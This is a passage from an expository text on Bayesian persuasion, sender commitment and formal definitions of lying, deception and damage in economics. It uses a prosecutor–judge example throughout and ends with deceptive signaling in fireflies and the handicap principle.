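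Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little further evidence after a "guilty" report would help the judge. The forensic test described earlier returns a match for 80 percent of guilty defendants and 20 percent of innocent ones. If she ran it unexpectedly on the 600 defendants with a "guilty" report, she would be right in 880 of 1,000 cases. But if the prosecutor expected her to test every defendant, he would redesign his policy so that her posterior probability of guilt before the test was either 0.2 or 0.8. She would then be right in 800 cases, the same number as if she relied on the test alone.

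### How much the sender reveals

The prosecutor gains from persuasion because evidence of innocence doesn't hurt him. The judge already acquits at her prior of 0.3, so lowering her posterior to zero leaves the verdict unchanged, and he can use those cases to offset others in which her posterior rises to 0.5 and she convicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that if the receiver has finitely many actions and strictly prefers one of them at her prior, the sender gains from persuasion whenever there is some information he would want to share if he had it.

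Elsewhere the answer depends on the shape of v̂. If v̂ is convex (bending upward), the sender benefits from spreading the receiver's posteriors as far apart as possible, so full disclosure is optimal. If it is concave (bending downward), any spread hurts him on average, so disclosing nothing is optimal. Little describes the case in between, where the receiver's support rises smoothly with her belief and each extra unit of support is worth the same to the sender. Every policy then gives him the same average payoff, so he gains nothing from commitment.

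Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to a lobbyist who can commission a study. A politician sets policy equal to her estimate of the social optimum ω, which lies between 0 and 1. The lobbyist's ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed extreme above 1 and α measures how much his ideal moves with the facts. Apart from terms he cannot influence on average, his payoff is (2α − 1) times the square of the politician's estimate. This is convex if α is above one half, so he commissions a fully revealing study, and concave if α is below one half, so he commissions none. How extreme ω* is makes no difference, because the loss it causes him is the same on average under every study.

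This prediction fits poorly with the common observation that industry-funded studies tend to favor the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that the lobbyists may be able to distort results afterward, or that the lobbyists' payoffs may differ from those in the example.

Commitment would also let the cheap-talk adviser with a bias of 0.12 keep the promise of honesty that he could not keep before.

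Two features of the prosecutor's policy hold much more widely. First, when the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain that it is the right one. If some guilty defendants received an "innocent" report, the prosecutor could switch them to "guilty", which would add convictions and make the "guilty" report more convincing. Second, when the receiver chooses among finitely many actions and is left uncertain about the state, she is indifferent between two actions. If the judge strictly preferred to convict after a "guilty" report, the prosecutor could give that report to a few more innocent defendants without changing her verdict. Kamenica and Gentzkow's proof of the second result excludes some coincidental ties in the sender's payoffs.

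A car dealer who controls what customers learn from a test drive would follow the same pattern. He would truthfully tell some customers that the car is wrong for them, which would make his encouragement of the others more credible. Under his best policy, the customers he encourages are only just willing to buy, and customers as a group gain nothing from the test drive.

A sender may reveal more to a receiver whose interests are closer to his own, as the lobbyist does once α passes one half. But a receiver who already leans the sender's way also needs less evidence, and the court case isolates this second effect. If the judge becomes less worried about wrongful convictions, she convicts at a lower posterior, and her preferences are then closer to the prosecutor's.

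| Posterior the judge requires | Innocent defendants reported "guilty" | Convictions, as a share of all defendants | Wrongful convictions, as a share of all defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 21 | 33% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 3 in 7 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 9 in 14 | 75% | 45% |
| 0.3 | All | 100% | 70% |

The prosecutor's payoff rises down the table while his reports become less informative. At a threshold of 0.3, the reports contain no information because the judge will convict without any. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that moving the receiver's preferences closer to the sender's never lowers the sender's best payoff, but it can lead the sender to reveal either more or less.

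### Where commitment comes from

Outside the model, something has to stop the prosecutor from changing an "innocent" report after he sees it. The law partly prevents this. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they fail to disclose material evidence favorable to the accused. A prosecutor who wants convictions will disclose all other evidence voluntarily. The ruling does not require him to look for favorable evidence, so he can design an investigation that may miss it. But it also limits him, as Kamenica and Gentzkow observe, because he would have to report an unexpected defense witness even if his preferred policy did not allow for one.

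Other senders bind themselves by making the policy public. A school can publish its grading rules, and a drug company must submit the design of a trial to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it collects data. A contract can specify which information a firm will seek for performance reviews. An auditor can help bind a laboratory to its registered protocol by confirming that the laboratory followed it. In a public taste test, the audience sees both the method and the result.

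The sender does not have to promise to publish every result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes stay the same if he can withhold results but cannot falsify them, as long as the receiver knows which test he ran. This is because the receiver is skeptical of silence, as in unraveling under verifiable disclosure. A judge who knows that the prosecutor ordered a DNA test but never hears the result will assume that it favored the defendant.

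Secret additional tests can be a more serious problem. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who commits to one public test but may then run others privately and publish only the results he likes. The option to run private tests need not hurt the prosecutor in the two-verdict court. After "guilty" he has his conviction, and after "innocent" no further test can help him, so an equilibrium with 60 percent convictions survives.

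This changes if the judge has a third verdict, conviction on a lesser charge, which she chooses when her posterior is between one third and two thirds. Suppose the prosecutor gets 2 for the lesser conviction and 3 for the full one, as in Dai and colleagues' example. With a prior of 0.3, his best policy produces a posterior of one third in 90 percent of cases and zero in the rest, for an average payoff of 1.8. But when the posterior is one third, he would like to run a secret conclusive test and reveal the result only if it proves guilt. A judge who suspects this will treat the lack of a further result as evidence of innocence, so her posterior falls below one third and she acquits.

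Dai and colleagues prove that a sender in this position cannot reach his full-commitment payoff if the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests he could run. If she knows the exact number, he can reassure her by running that many uninformative tests and disclosing them all. They are motivated by drug research, where companies can run further trials after approval without registering them in advance. They cite a count in which only 40.9 percent of trials with results due in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year reporting deadline.

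Little is more doubtful about commitment in general. He thinks the assumption is a stretch for most conversations between individuals and unlikely to hold in election campaigns, where politicians are under great pressure to exaggerate. He finds it more plausible for a partisan news outlet, whose managers set general guidance on slant rather than dictate each story, and for anyone who commissions a study whose results the audience will see. Repeated dealings can also restrain a sender who wants people to believe him next time, and in some models the sender then behaves almost as he would have under commitment. But Little warns that such results do not show that commitment explains persuasion in real life. Besides the power to commit, the sender needs a good idea of the receiver's prior and her threshold for action.

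He ends by challenging the whole approach. He says there is an important trade-off between sending a favorable message often and having people believe it, but that this trade-off also appears in models without commitment. He is not sure what other clean and widely applicable insight the approach offers, and he adds that it has influenced theorists far more than empirical researchers.

The model is useful even where nobody can commit, because it limits how much any sender can gain. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender does at least as well under full commitment as in any other communication game with the same prior and payoffs. In the court case, the conviction rate therefore cannot exceed 60 percent under any rules of communication. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) compares full commitment with cheap talk and finds that, with finitely many states and actions, commitment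 is generally valuable only to a sender who benefits from randomizing. The prosecutor does benefit, since without randomizing he could do no better than the 30 percent that full disclosure gives him.

### When commitment is incomplete

Many institutions that issue reports are independent only some of the time. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) model this with a probability χ, the sender's credibility. The sender announces a reporting policy, and the institution follows it with probability χ. Otherwise, the sender learns the state and chooses the message himself. The receiver cannot tell which happened.

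In the court case, a prosecutor who gets to choose the message always says "guilty". He can offset this by announcing a stricter policy. At χ = 0.8, he announces that 2/7 of innocent defendants will get a "guilty" report, instead of the 3/7 he would announce under full commitment, and his interference raises the actual share to 3/7. The judge's posterior after a "guilty" report is still 0.5, and she still convicts 60 percent of defendants.

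The remedy reaches its limit when χ falls to 4/7, about 0.57, where the announced policy is fully honest and all the false reports come from interference. If χ is any lower, more than half the defendants with a "guilty" report are innocent, so the judge acquits everyone and the conviction rate drops from 60 percent to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such collapses are typical: whenever a sender can benefit from persuasion, there is some prior and some level of credibility at which a slight loss of credibility causes a sudden drop in his payoff.

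The judge is equally well off at every level of χ. But with more than two actions, the receiver may benefit from a less credible sender. In Lipnowski and colleagues' example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and has the central bank report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm can invest 0, 1 or 2. It invests 2 if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 0.75, 0 if it thinks the probability is below 0.25, and 1 in between.

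With full credibility, the leader commissions a report that is right three times out of four. The firm invests 1.5 on average and expects a profit of 1/4, the same as with no report. At a credibility of 2/3, that report would no longer persuade the firm to invest 2, so the leader commissions a fully revealing one. Even allowing for her interference, the firm then gives good news a 0.75 chance of being true. Average investment falls to 4/3, but the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3 because the leader must provide better information to persuade it. Below 2/3, even a fully revealing report cannot persuade the firm to invest 2, and it invests 1 whatever the bank reports.

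*Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (Min, 2021) allows the sender's payoff to depend on the state as well. According to Lipnowski and colleagues' summary of the results, a higher probability of commitment never hurts the sender. In the standard example of Crawford and Sobel's model, introducing some chance of commitment where there was none makes both players strictly better off.

These calculations assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender wants. One defense of this assumption is that a sender powerful enough to commit could also steer others toward the equilibrium he prefers. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) notes that this defense is less convincing when the sender's commitment is itself weak. At χ = 4/7, the prosecutor cannot push the judge's posterior above 0.5, so if the judge acquitted when indifferent, the prosecutor would fail at exactly that value of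 χ.

In other settings, the receiver cannot observe the policy but can observe how often each message occurs. Employers may know what share of a university's students get an A without knowing how the university awards grades. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a policy credible if the sender cannot gain by secretly switching to another one that produces each message as often as the original did.

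Lin and Liu's example of a used-car seller has the same numbers as the court case. Thirty percent of the cars are good, buyers need a posterior of at least 0.5 that a car is good, and the seller's best policy with full commitment is to pass every good car and 3/7 of the bad ones. But she values an unsold good car more than an unsold bad one. She could secretly fail all the good cars and pass 6/7 of the bad ones. Buyers would still see 60 percent of cars pass, and she would keep the good cars. Buyers who realize this won't trust a pass, and Lin and Liu show that the seller can't sell any cars under a credible policy.

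A school that wants employers to hire its graduates faces the same numbers but gains more from placing an able student than a weak one. Swapping able students for weak ones would hurt it, so its best policy under full commitment remains credible.

The prosecutor falls between the seller and the school. He gets a payoff of 1 from any conviction, so swapping guilty defendants for innocent ones gains him nothing. Lin and Liu show that every policy is credible for a sender whose payoff does not depend on the state, so he can still get convictions in 60 percent of cases if the judge sees only the overall frequency of his reports. This would fail if he even slightly preferred to convict the innocent, because he would then be in the seller's position and the judge would acquit everyone. A slight preference for convicting the guilty would instead give him a positive reason to keep to the policy.

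Repeated interaction can give a receiver the message frequencies she needs. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* considers a sender and receiver who interact many times, where the receiver never learns whether earlier messages were true. When the state in each round is independent of the others, the sender can deviate undetected exactly when the message frequencies stay the same. In such a court, the judge would notice if the prosecutor started calling 80 percent of defendants guilty instead of the usual 60 percent, but could not tell whether the 60 percent he normally accuses are the right ones.

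## Lying, deception and damage as separate notions

Under the prosecutor's best policy, the judge convicts 300 innocent defendants in every 1,000 cases, although she knows exactly how he produces his reports. It is not obvious whether he has lied to her, deceived her or harmed her, and the answers can differ. Sobel defines lying, deception and damage separately in *Lying and Deception in Games*. He follows the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished between what a speaker says, how the audience interprets it and what happens as a result.

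### The definitions

A **lie** depends only on accepted meaning. Suppose the sender and receiver share a language in which the message m_A means "the state is in the set A". A sender who knows that the state is ω lies if he sends m_A when ω is not in A. If ω is in A, his message is true, and it is the whole truth if A contains only ω. A message with no accepted meaning, such as a shrug, is neither true nor a lie.

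This definition does not depend on the receiver's reaction or the sender's purpose. Some philosophers also require an intention to deceive. To support his narrower version, Sobel cites an experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, in which people judged eight stories that varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it was false and whether he meant to deceive. All three features affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most. The definition still departs from ordinary usage in places, since it counts most ironic remarks as lies.

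**Deception** concerns beliefs. Let μ(· | m) be the receiver's posterior after message m. The message is deceptive in state ω if the sender had another message n, after which she would have thought ω possible, such that:

μ(· | m) = p × μ(· | n) + (1 − p) × ρ

Here p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that gives the true state zero probability. The posterior after m is therefore a mixture of the posterior after n and ρ. Sobel proves that this condition holds exactly when m, compared with n, does not raise the odds of the true state against any other state and lowers them against at least one.

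Suppose a patient has bacterial infection A but does not know whether she has A, a virus or bacterial infection B. A careful report would leave her with probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for the virus and 0.2 for B. A slanted report would leave her with 0.3, 0.18 and 0.52. The slanted report is deceptive because the posterior it produces is a weighted average of the careful report's posterior, with weight 0.6, and the false certainty that she has B, with weight 0.4.

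**Strong deception** is a narrower notion. It requires the better message to move the receiver straight toward the truth:

μ(· | n) = p × μ(· | m) + (1 − p) × I(· | ω)

I(· | ω) means certainty that the state is ω. Moving from m to n must then reduce the probability of every false state in the same proportion. A report that left the patient with 0.20 for A, 0.48 for the virus and 0.32 for B would be strongly deceptive, since the careful report would cut both false probabilities by three eighths. The slanted report is not strongly deceptive, because it makes her overestimate B but underestimate the virus. When there are only two states, as in the court case, every deceptive message is strongly deceptive.

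**Damage** concerns decisions. If a(m) is the receiver's action after message m, the message is damaging in state ω when some other message n would have led her to a better one:

u(a(m), ω) < u(a(n), ω)

### When deception must do damage

Deception can improve a decision by accident. Suppose an antibiotic cures both bacterial infections, and the patient will take it only if she is at least 75 percent sure that her illness is bacterial. The careful report puts that probability at 70 percent, so she refuses the drug. The slanted report puts it at 82 percent, so she takes the drug and recovers.

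The luck disappears if each illness has its own drug and every mistake is equally bad. She then takes the right drug after the careful report and the drug for B after the slanted one. Sobel calls such preferences state-specific, meaning that each state has one correct action and every other action is worth nothing. He proves that with these preferences, a receiver who gets a deceptive message would have done at least as well with some other message. Whatever the receiver's preferences, a strongly deceptive message damages her if none of her best actions after it would also have been best after the more accurate message.

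In equilibrium, a sender who shares the receiver's payoffs never sends a damaging message, because it would hurt him too. A credulous receiver, who takes messages at their accepted meaning, is damaged by every lie if all lies are strongly deceptive and change her decision in this way.

*On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel, 2023) extends the approach by matching each notion of deception to a class of decisions. Strong deception suits someone who knows nothing about the receiver's preferences, because it predicts damage whatever those preferences are. The blend definition suits a buyer choosing one of several products. For a receiver who only accepts or rejects a proposal, a message is deceptive if, compared with another message, it makes a bad proposal seem more likely to be acceptable or a good one less likely.

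By this last standard, the slanted report does not deceive the patient who is deciding about the general antibiotic. It misinforms her about which infection she has but moves her toward the right answer to the only question she has to decide. A regulator who knows what consumers are deciding can therefore use a definition suited to that decision. Under such a definition, however, the same advertisement may deceive one customer and not another.

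### Exaggeration, half-truths and silence

A lie need not deceive anyone. Sellers exaggerate the quality of their products and referees exaggerate the merits of their former students, but people who expect this make allowances. Sobel says this is sometimes called puffery. In Kartik's model, the receiver sees through the sender's exaggeration, but the literal truth would have deceived her because she would have discounted that too. Similarly, if all referees exaggerate, one who describes a good student accurately, without explaining that he isn't exaggerating, leads the reader to underrate the student.

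The reverse case is deceiving people with true statements, which Todd Rogers and colleagues call **paltering**. One of Sobel's examples is a Kellogg's advertising campaign, which claimed that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20 percent more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. The company could cite a study, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that the claim was misleading, though not literally false, because half the children in the study showed no improvement. A full description of the evidence would have given parents more accurate beliefs.

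People who want to mislead seem to prefer to do it without lying. In the experiment reported in *Deceptive Communication*, senders chose evasion over direct lies, particularly when they could evade by telling part of the truth, so a rule against lying would not stop them from misleading others.

A sender can also use true statements to deceive the receiver about himself. Sobel describes one of his earlier models, in which a sender with opposed interests tells the truth for a while, making the receiver more confident that he is on her side, and exploits her later.

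Partial disclosure is deceptive when full disclosure was possible and the receiver would have believed it. The sender described earlier knows his number three times out of four and hides it when it is below one third. If his number is 0.1 and he stays silent, the receiver estimates it at one third, but she would have estimated it at 0.1 if he had revealed it. He has not lied, but he has deceived her and led her to a worse decision.

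A poker bluff involves no lie either, because a bet has no accepted meaning in ordinary language. Suppose a player is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand and can bet an amount equal to the pot. In equilibrium, he bets with all his winning hands and half his losing ones. His opponent knows this, so after a bet she thinks there is a one-third chance that he has a losing hand. The bluff is still deceptive, because she would have known he had a losing hand if he hadn't bet.

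Sobel also requires a bluff to be something the player would not do if his opponent could see his cards. A sender can meet that condition without deceiving anyone. An able worker who gets a degree only to prove her ability is engaged in what Sobel calls a charade. She would not get the degree if employers already knew her ability, but it gives them an accurate belief about her.

People may deceive out of kindness. A doctor who withholds details of a terminal diagnosis deceives the patient if a fuller account would have given her more accurate beliefs. Gneezy, whose 2005 paper *Deception: The Role of Consequences* reports experiments on lying, writes that he became interested in the subject when his dying father's physicians led him to believe something they thought untrue.

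The omission damages the patient in Sobel's sense if she would have stopped a painful treatment had she known the information, but not if she would have made the same choices anyway. Any distress the doctor spares her is left out in either case, because the formula for damage includes only the effects of decisions.

### Why a rational receiver can still be deceived

Some economists rule out deception in equilibrium because a rational receiver's beliefs are right on average. Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani use "deception" only for cases where the sender induces and exploits false beliefs, and they count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the prior and the sender's actual strategy.

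Sobel instead evaluates a message by its effect in the state that actually occurred. When half the defendants with a "guilty" report are guilty, a posterior of 0.5 is correct for the group, but too low for each guilty defendant and too high for each innocent one. The judge knows that some of the reports will mislead her, but not which ones. She can avoid deception only by ignoring all the reports, which would mean losing any useful information they contain.

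In Crawford and Sobel's model, a receiver may prefer a relationship in which some messages damage her to one in which none do. With a bias of 0.12, a sender whose state is 0.3 says "high", and the receiver chooses 0.63. She would have done better if he had said "low", because she would then have chosen 0.13, which is closer to 0.3. The same is true for every state between 0.26 and 0.38, or 12 percent of cases. But she still does better on average than if she ignored him.

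These damaging messages are not deceptive under the blend definition. "Low" would have led the receiver to a better action, but it would have ruled out the true state of 0.3, so it does not count as more accurate. This seems odd when states are points on a scale. Sobel acknowledges that his definition treats all false states alike, and suggests that a different version could count a belief concentrated near the truth as more accurate than one concentrated far away.

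### The messages in the court case

If the prosecutor knows whether each defendant is guilty, the definitions give the following results for his best policy. The results depend partly on whether "guilty" and "innocent" refer to whether the defendant committed the crime or only to whether the test came back positive or negative.

| Report and defendant | Cases per 1,000 | A lie if the words describe the defendant? | A lie if they describe the test? | Deceptive? | Damaging? |
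|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Guilty", guilty defendant | 300 | No | No | No | No |
| "Guilty", innocent defendant | 300 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Innocent", innocent defendant | 400 | No | No | No | No |

When the defendant is innocent, the "guilty" report leaves the judge believing there is a 0.5 probability of guilt, while an "innocent" report would have made her certain of the truth. In the formula, the posterior after "guilty" is an equal mixture of the posterior after "innocent" and certainty of guilt. When the defendant is guilty, an "innocent" report would have made her certain of something false, so the prosecutor had no better message.

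Changing the meaning of the word turns 300 lies into 300 true statements but doesn't affect any belief or verdict. A prosecutor could therefore follow a strict rule against lying by adding "according to the test" to each report. If the judge already knows the policy, the addition gives her no new information.

Calling the prosecutor's influence damaging assumes that the judge convicts when she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Sobel excludes such ties from his general result, but the prosecutor could avoid the tie and still damage the judge in nearly as many cases.

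What the prosecutor knows matters more. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that he has no more information than the judge. If he sees only the test result, he too assigns a probability of 0.5 to the defendant's guilt after a positive test, and an honest report of the result tells her everything he knows. Sobel suggests judging an imperfectly informed sender by what he observed. By that standard, the prosecutor neither lies nor deceives when he reports the result, though he chose a test he knew would come back positive for three in seven innocent people.

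### Misled compared with what?

Calling someone misled implies comparing her beliefs with those she could or should have had. The table compares three possible baselines: the truth, the receiver's prior, and the beliefs that the best available message would have produced. The last row uses the earlier example of the prosecutor who can prove the truth in 80 percent of cases and stays silent about a defendant he could clear.

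| Message | Judge's probability for the true state, before and after | Misled compared with the truth? | Compared with the prior? | Compared with the best available message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Guilty", guilty defendant | 0.3, then 0.5 | Yes | No | No |
| "Guilty", innocent defendant | 0.7, then 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Innocent", innocent defendant | 0.7, then 1 | No | No | No |
| Silence about a defendant he could clear | 0.7, then 0.92 | Yes | No | Yes |

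Sobel finds the truth too demanding as a baseline for judging deception, because it would make the sender responsible for any remaining uncertainty, even if he could not reduce it. Counting a receiver as deceived only if she assigns the true state zero probability would be too lenient, since a sender can rarely induce such a belief in a rational receiver.

Sobel sees two shortcomings in using the prior as the baseline. A judge might be so suspicious of defendants that she raises her probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.4 whatever the prosecutor says. If the defendant is innocent, every message the prosecutor could send would count as deceptive, even though none of them influenced her and he could not avoid sending one. With the best available message as the baseline, a sender who has finitely many messages can always avoid deception, and a receiver whose beliefs don't depend on the message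 cannot be deceived. Sobel considers both properties essential.

Using the prior as the baseline also means that much selective disclosure doesn't count as deception. A seller who reveals one fault and hides a worse one may still leave the buyer better informed than before. In a case that Sobel discusses, the company Machinima paid people to feature Xbox footage in their online videos and asked them not to mention the payments. Nobody showed that the reviews were false, but the FTC argued that viewers might have interpreted them differently if they had known about the payments.

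One objection to Sobel's baseline is that it counts too much omission as deception. The prosecutor in the table's last row deceives the judge by staying silent, even though she acquits the defendant anyway and is closer to the truth than before. If he always had proof, his silence would reveal innocence with certainty and deceive nobody. So whether he deceives her depends on how often other prosecutors lack evidence. Sobel also worries that the blend definition permits "too much" deception, because many posteriors count as improvements on any belief short of the truth.

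The objection is strongest if deception is always wrong, which Sobel's definition does not imply. Under the FTC's guidelines, a practice is deceptive only if it misleads a consumer who is acting reasonably and has a material effect on her. This second requirement is close to Sobel's notion of damage, and it would excuse the harmless silence in court but not the Kellogg's advertisement if the claim affected what parents bought. Some omissions would still be hard cases, such as when an audit would cost a small firm more than disclosure is worth to it. Sobel warns that restrictions on deception can hurt both sides if the cost of disclosure drives firms out of business. Heavy penalties can push senders toward full disclosure, but the players may also settle into babbling, where receivers ignore the messages and so are not deceived.

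Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, use a fourth baseline, the belief the receiver would have reached if the sender had followed his expected policy. They argue that a sender can deceive people only relative to what they expect of him. In the court case, the prosecutor deceives the judge only if he changes a report that his policy required to be "innocent", so the 300 wrongful convictions under his best policy involve no deception.

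This baseline helps explain why a sender would keep to a policy he has committed to. Suppose deception lowers the prosecutor's payoff by k times the change he causes in the judge's belief. Switching a report from "innocent" to "guilty" raises her probability of guilt by 0.5 and gets him a conviction, which adds 1 to his payoff, so he keeps to his policy if k is at least 2. But because the baseline is taken from the policy, it can't be used to determine whether the policy itself is misleading, which is the main question about a sender who openly commits to one.

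The choice between penalizing lies and penalizing deception also affects what senders say. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models a sender who faces one penalty for departing from the literal meaning of words and another for leaving the receiver with beliefs that differ from his own. The language is imperfect, so even a literally correct statement contains some error. For example, a job applicant's grades and past job titles may make him seem better or worse than he is.

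Suppose the applicant knows his ability exactly, and his ability and the error in his credentials each have a variance of 1. In the model, c is the weight on lying and e is the weight on deception.

| Penalties | Average exaggeration | Share of the variation in ability that the employer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Lying only (c = 1, e = 0) | 0.50 | 50% |
| Lying and deception (c = 1, e = 4) | 0.81 | 95% |
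| Heavier penalty for lying (c = 4, e = 4) | 0.15 | 72% |

A penalty for deception makes the applicant correct for misleading credentials, so the employer learns more even though the applicant exaggerates more. A heavier penalty for lying keeps his statements closer to the literal record, including its errors. The employer in this model knows how much applicants exaggerate and subtracts that amount. If she took their statements literally, the extra exaggeration would mislead her.

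## Deceptive signals in evolution

Sobel's definitions don't depend on the sender's intentions, but they still assume a sender who observes the state and picks a message. A firefly that lures males of another species to their deaths inherits her flashes and need not understand their effect. Biologists and philosophers call this **functional deception** and identify it by what a signal does and whom it benefits. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modeled it by replacing rational choice in Lewis's signaling game with natural selection and learning, most fully in his book *Signals* (2010).

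### How signals get their meaning

In the **Lewis–Skyrms game**, the sender's strategy gives the probability of each signal in each state, like a signaling policy, and the receiver's strategy gives the probability of each act after each signal. Animals inherit these strategies, and payoffs represent reproductive success, so strategies with higher payoffs become more common in later generations.

The **replicator equation** describes this process:

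ẋᵢ = xᵢ × (πᵢ − π̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, ẋᵢ is the rate at which that share changes, πᵢ is the strategy's payoff and π̄ is the population's average payoff. A strategy spreads when its payoff is above average and declines when it is below. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, use one set of these equations for senders and another for receivers.

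In the two-state game described earlier, both parties earn 1 if the receiver's act matches the state. Suppose 60 percent of senders happen to use one code and 40 percent use the opposite one, while receivers are evenly split. Receivers who follow the more common code earn 0.6, compared with an average of 0.5 for all receivers, so their share starts to grow. Once these receivers are in the majority, senders who use that code also do better than average. The two populations end up sharing a single code without any animal having proposed or agreed to it.

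Selection does not always produce a perfect code, even when sender and receiver have identical interests. Martínez (2019), in *Deception as Cooperation*, cites simulations of a game with three states, three signals and three acts in which just under 5 percent of starting populations never reached one.

### Information and misinformation

Skyrms defines the information a signal carries about a state by how much it changes the state's probability:

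log₂ [P(state | signal) ÷ P(state)]

The result is 1 if the signal doubles a state's probability, −1 if it halves it and 0 if it leaves it unchanged. The signal's informational content is the list of these numbers, one for each state. Under the prosecutor's best policy, a "guilty" report raises the probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5 and lowers the probability of innocence from 0.7 to 0.5, so its content is about +0.74 for guilt and −0.49 for innocence.

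Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects that receivers need to know how probable each state is now, and that learning how far the probabilities have moved adds nothing useful. For example, a forecast of a 50 percent chance of rain can guide a decision even where it rains on half of all days, but Skyrms's formula, which measures the change in probability, gives zero for both rain and no rain. He suggests that a signal's content could instead be the list of probabilities after the signal. He doubts that we need to pick one account, since a signal can be related to the world in several ways.

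Skyrms defines a signal as carrying misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. He calls the signal deceptive if the sender sends misinformation systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. He measures the benefit and the expense by comparing each party's payoff with what it would have been if the receiver had known the truth.

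The "guilty" report about an innocent defendant meets all these conditions. It lowers the judge's estimate of the probability of innocence, gets the prosecutor a conviction he would not otherwise have had, and leaves the judge with a wrong verdict. Skyrms judges misinformation against the receiver's prior, whereas Sobel compares a message with the best one available, but this report is misleading by both standards.

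Evolutionary definitions of deception require a benefit to the sender instead of the intention that older definitions require. Fallis and Lewis (2017) explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that a definition of deception has to exclude signals that mislead by accident. If misleading a receiver increases the sender's number of offspring, selection will preserve the behavior, so it does not recur by accident.

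### Fireflies that eat their suitors

Male fireflies flash as they fly, and females of their species answer from a perch. Females of several species in the genus *Photuris* also answer males of other species, often from the genus *Photinus*, and try to eat those that approach. The females get a meal and defensive toxins that they cannot make themselves.

Suppose that approaching an answering flash earns a male 1 if it comes from a mate and −4 if it comes from a predator, and that ignoring it earns him 0. If a share f of these flashes is false, his average payoff from approaching is:

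(1 − f) × 1 + f × (−4) = 1 − 5f

Males benefit on average from approaching as long as f, the fraction of flashes that are false, is below one fifth. When 10 percent of flashes are false, males gain 0.5 on average by approaching, so selection favors males that respond. At 30 percent they lose 0.5, and males that ignore the flashes leave more offspring. As responsive males become rarer, the flash stops working for the predators and for the honest females whose signal they copied. The deception can therefore last only while it is rare enough. *Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) notes more generally that receivers gain nothing by listening when lying is common, and that signaling is useless once they stop.

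The threshold depends on how dangerous a false flash is. The loss of 4 could be an average, with one in ten males that approach a false flash being eaten and each losing 40. If only one in 25 were eaten, the average loss would be 1.6, and males would benefit on average from approaching until about 38 percent of flashes were false.

Predators that use deceptive signals often fail to catch their prey. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) reports 92 observations of *Photuris lugubris* females hunting *Photinus palaciosi* males, made over about three weeks in 2023 in a forest in central Mexico. The female exchanged signals with at least one male in 83 observations, but caught one in only nine of the 92 (9.8 percent). All nine captures came on the female's first attack of the night, although some females attacked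 as many as six times. James Lloyd had earlier observed another *Photuris* species and found capture rates of 4, 9, 20 and 54 percent for four prey species.

The males' caution may explain many of the failures. Males fly directly toward females of their own species, but near a predator they often hovered within a meter, exchanging signals for several minutes without coming closer. Those that landed often walked toward her slowly, and males generally dropped several centimeters when she approached. Maquitico and colleagues connect this caution to the life–dinner principle, which holds that selection acts more strongly on prey than on predators because a predator that fails loses a meal, while prey that fails loses its life.

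These figures do not show whether fewer than one flash in five is false, because the researchers recorded hunting success and not the proportion of honest and false flashes. They also did not mark the females, so they may have counted some more than once, and they probably missed some successful hunters early in the night. The males' behavior suggests that a model in which a male either approaches or ignores a flash is too simple, since he can also respond and then inspect the female before landing.

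### Costly signals and partial honesty

The firefly's flash stays useful because most of the females that send it are honest. Biologists have also looked for mechanisms in nature that make lying unprofitable. Amotz Zahavi's **handicap principle** holds that signals between animals with conflicting interests can stay honest because sending them burdens the sender. Such a signal can be reliable if only an animal in the right condition finds it worth sending.

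John Maynard Smith turned this idea into the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a child may beg a parent for food. The child knows whether it is needy or healthy, but the parent does not. Because they are related, each counts part of the other's fitness as its own.

Suppose that a parent and child each value the other's fitness at half their own, and that 30 percent of children are needy. Food adds 0.8 to a needy child's fitness and 0.3 to a healthy child's, and giving it away reduces the parent's fitness by 0.3. Feeding a needy child is worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.1 to the parent, while feeding a healthy one is worth 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.15, so the parent wants to feed only needy children. But both kinds of children want the food, because it is worth 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 to a needy child and 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to a healthy one.

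If begging reduces a child's payoff by between 0.15 and 0.65, only needy children gain from it, so the parent can trust the signal. If the reduction is below 0.15, healthy children would beg too if the parent always responded.

Full honesty of this kind has two weaknesses. First, the cost that keeps a signal honest can be so high that both parties would be better off if the signal had never evolved, a problem Carl Bergstrom and colleagues identified in 1997 (Quanta Magazine, 2013). Second, proving that an honest population is stable does not show that evolution could produce one.

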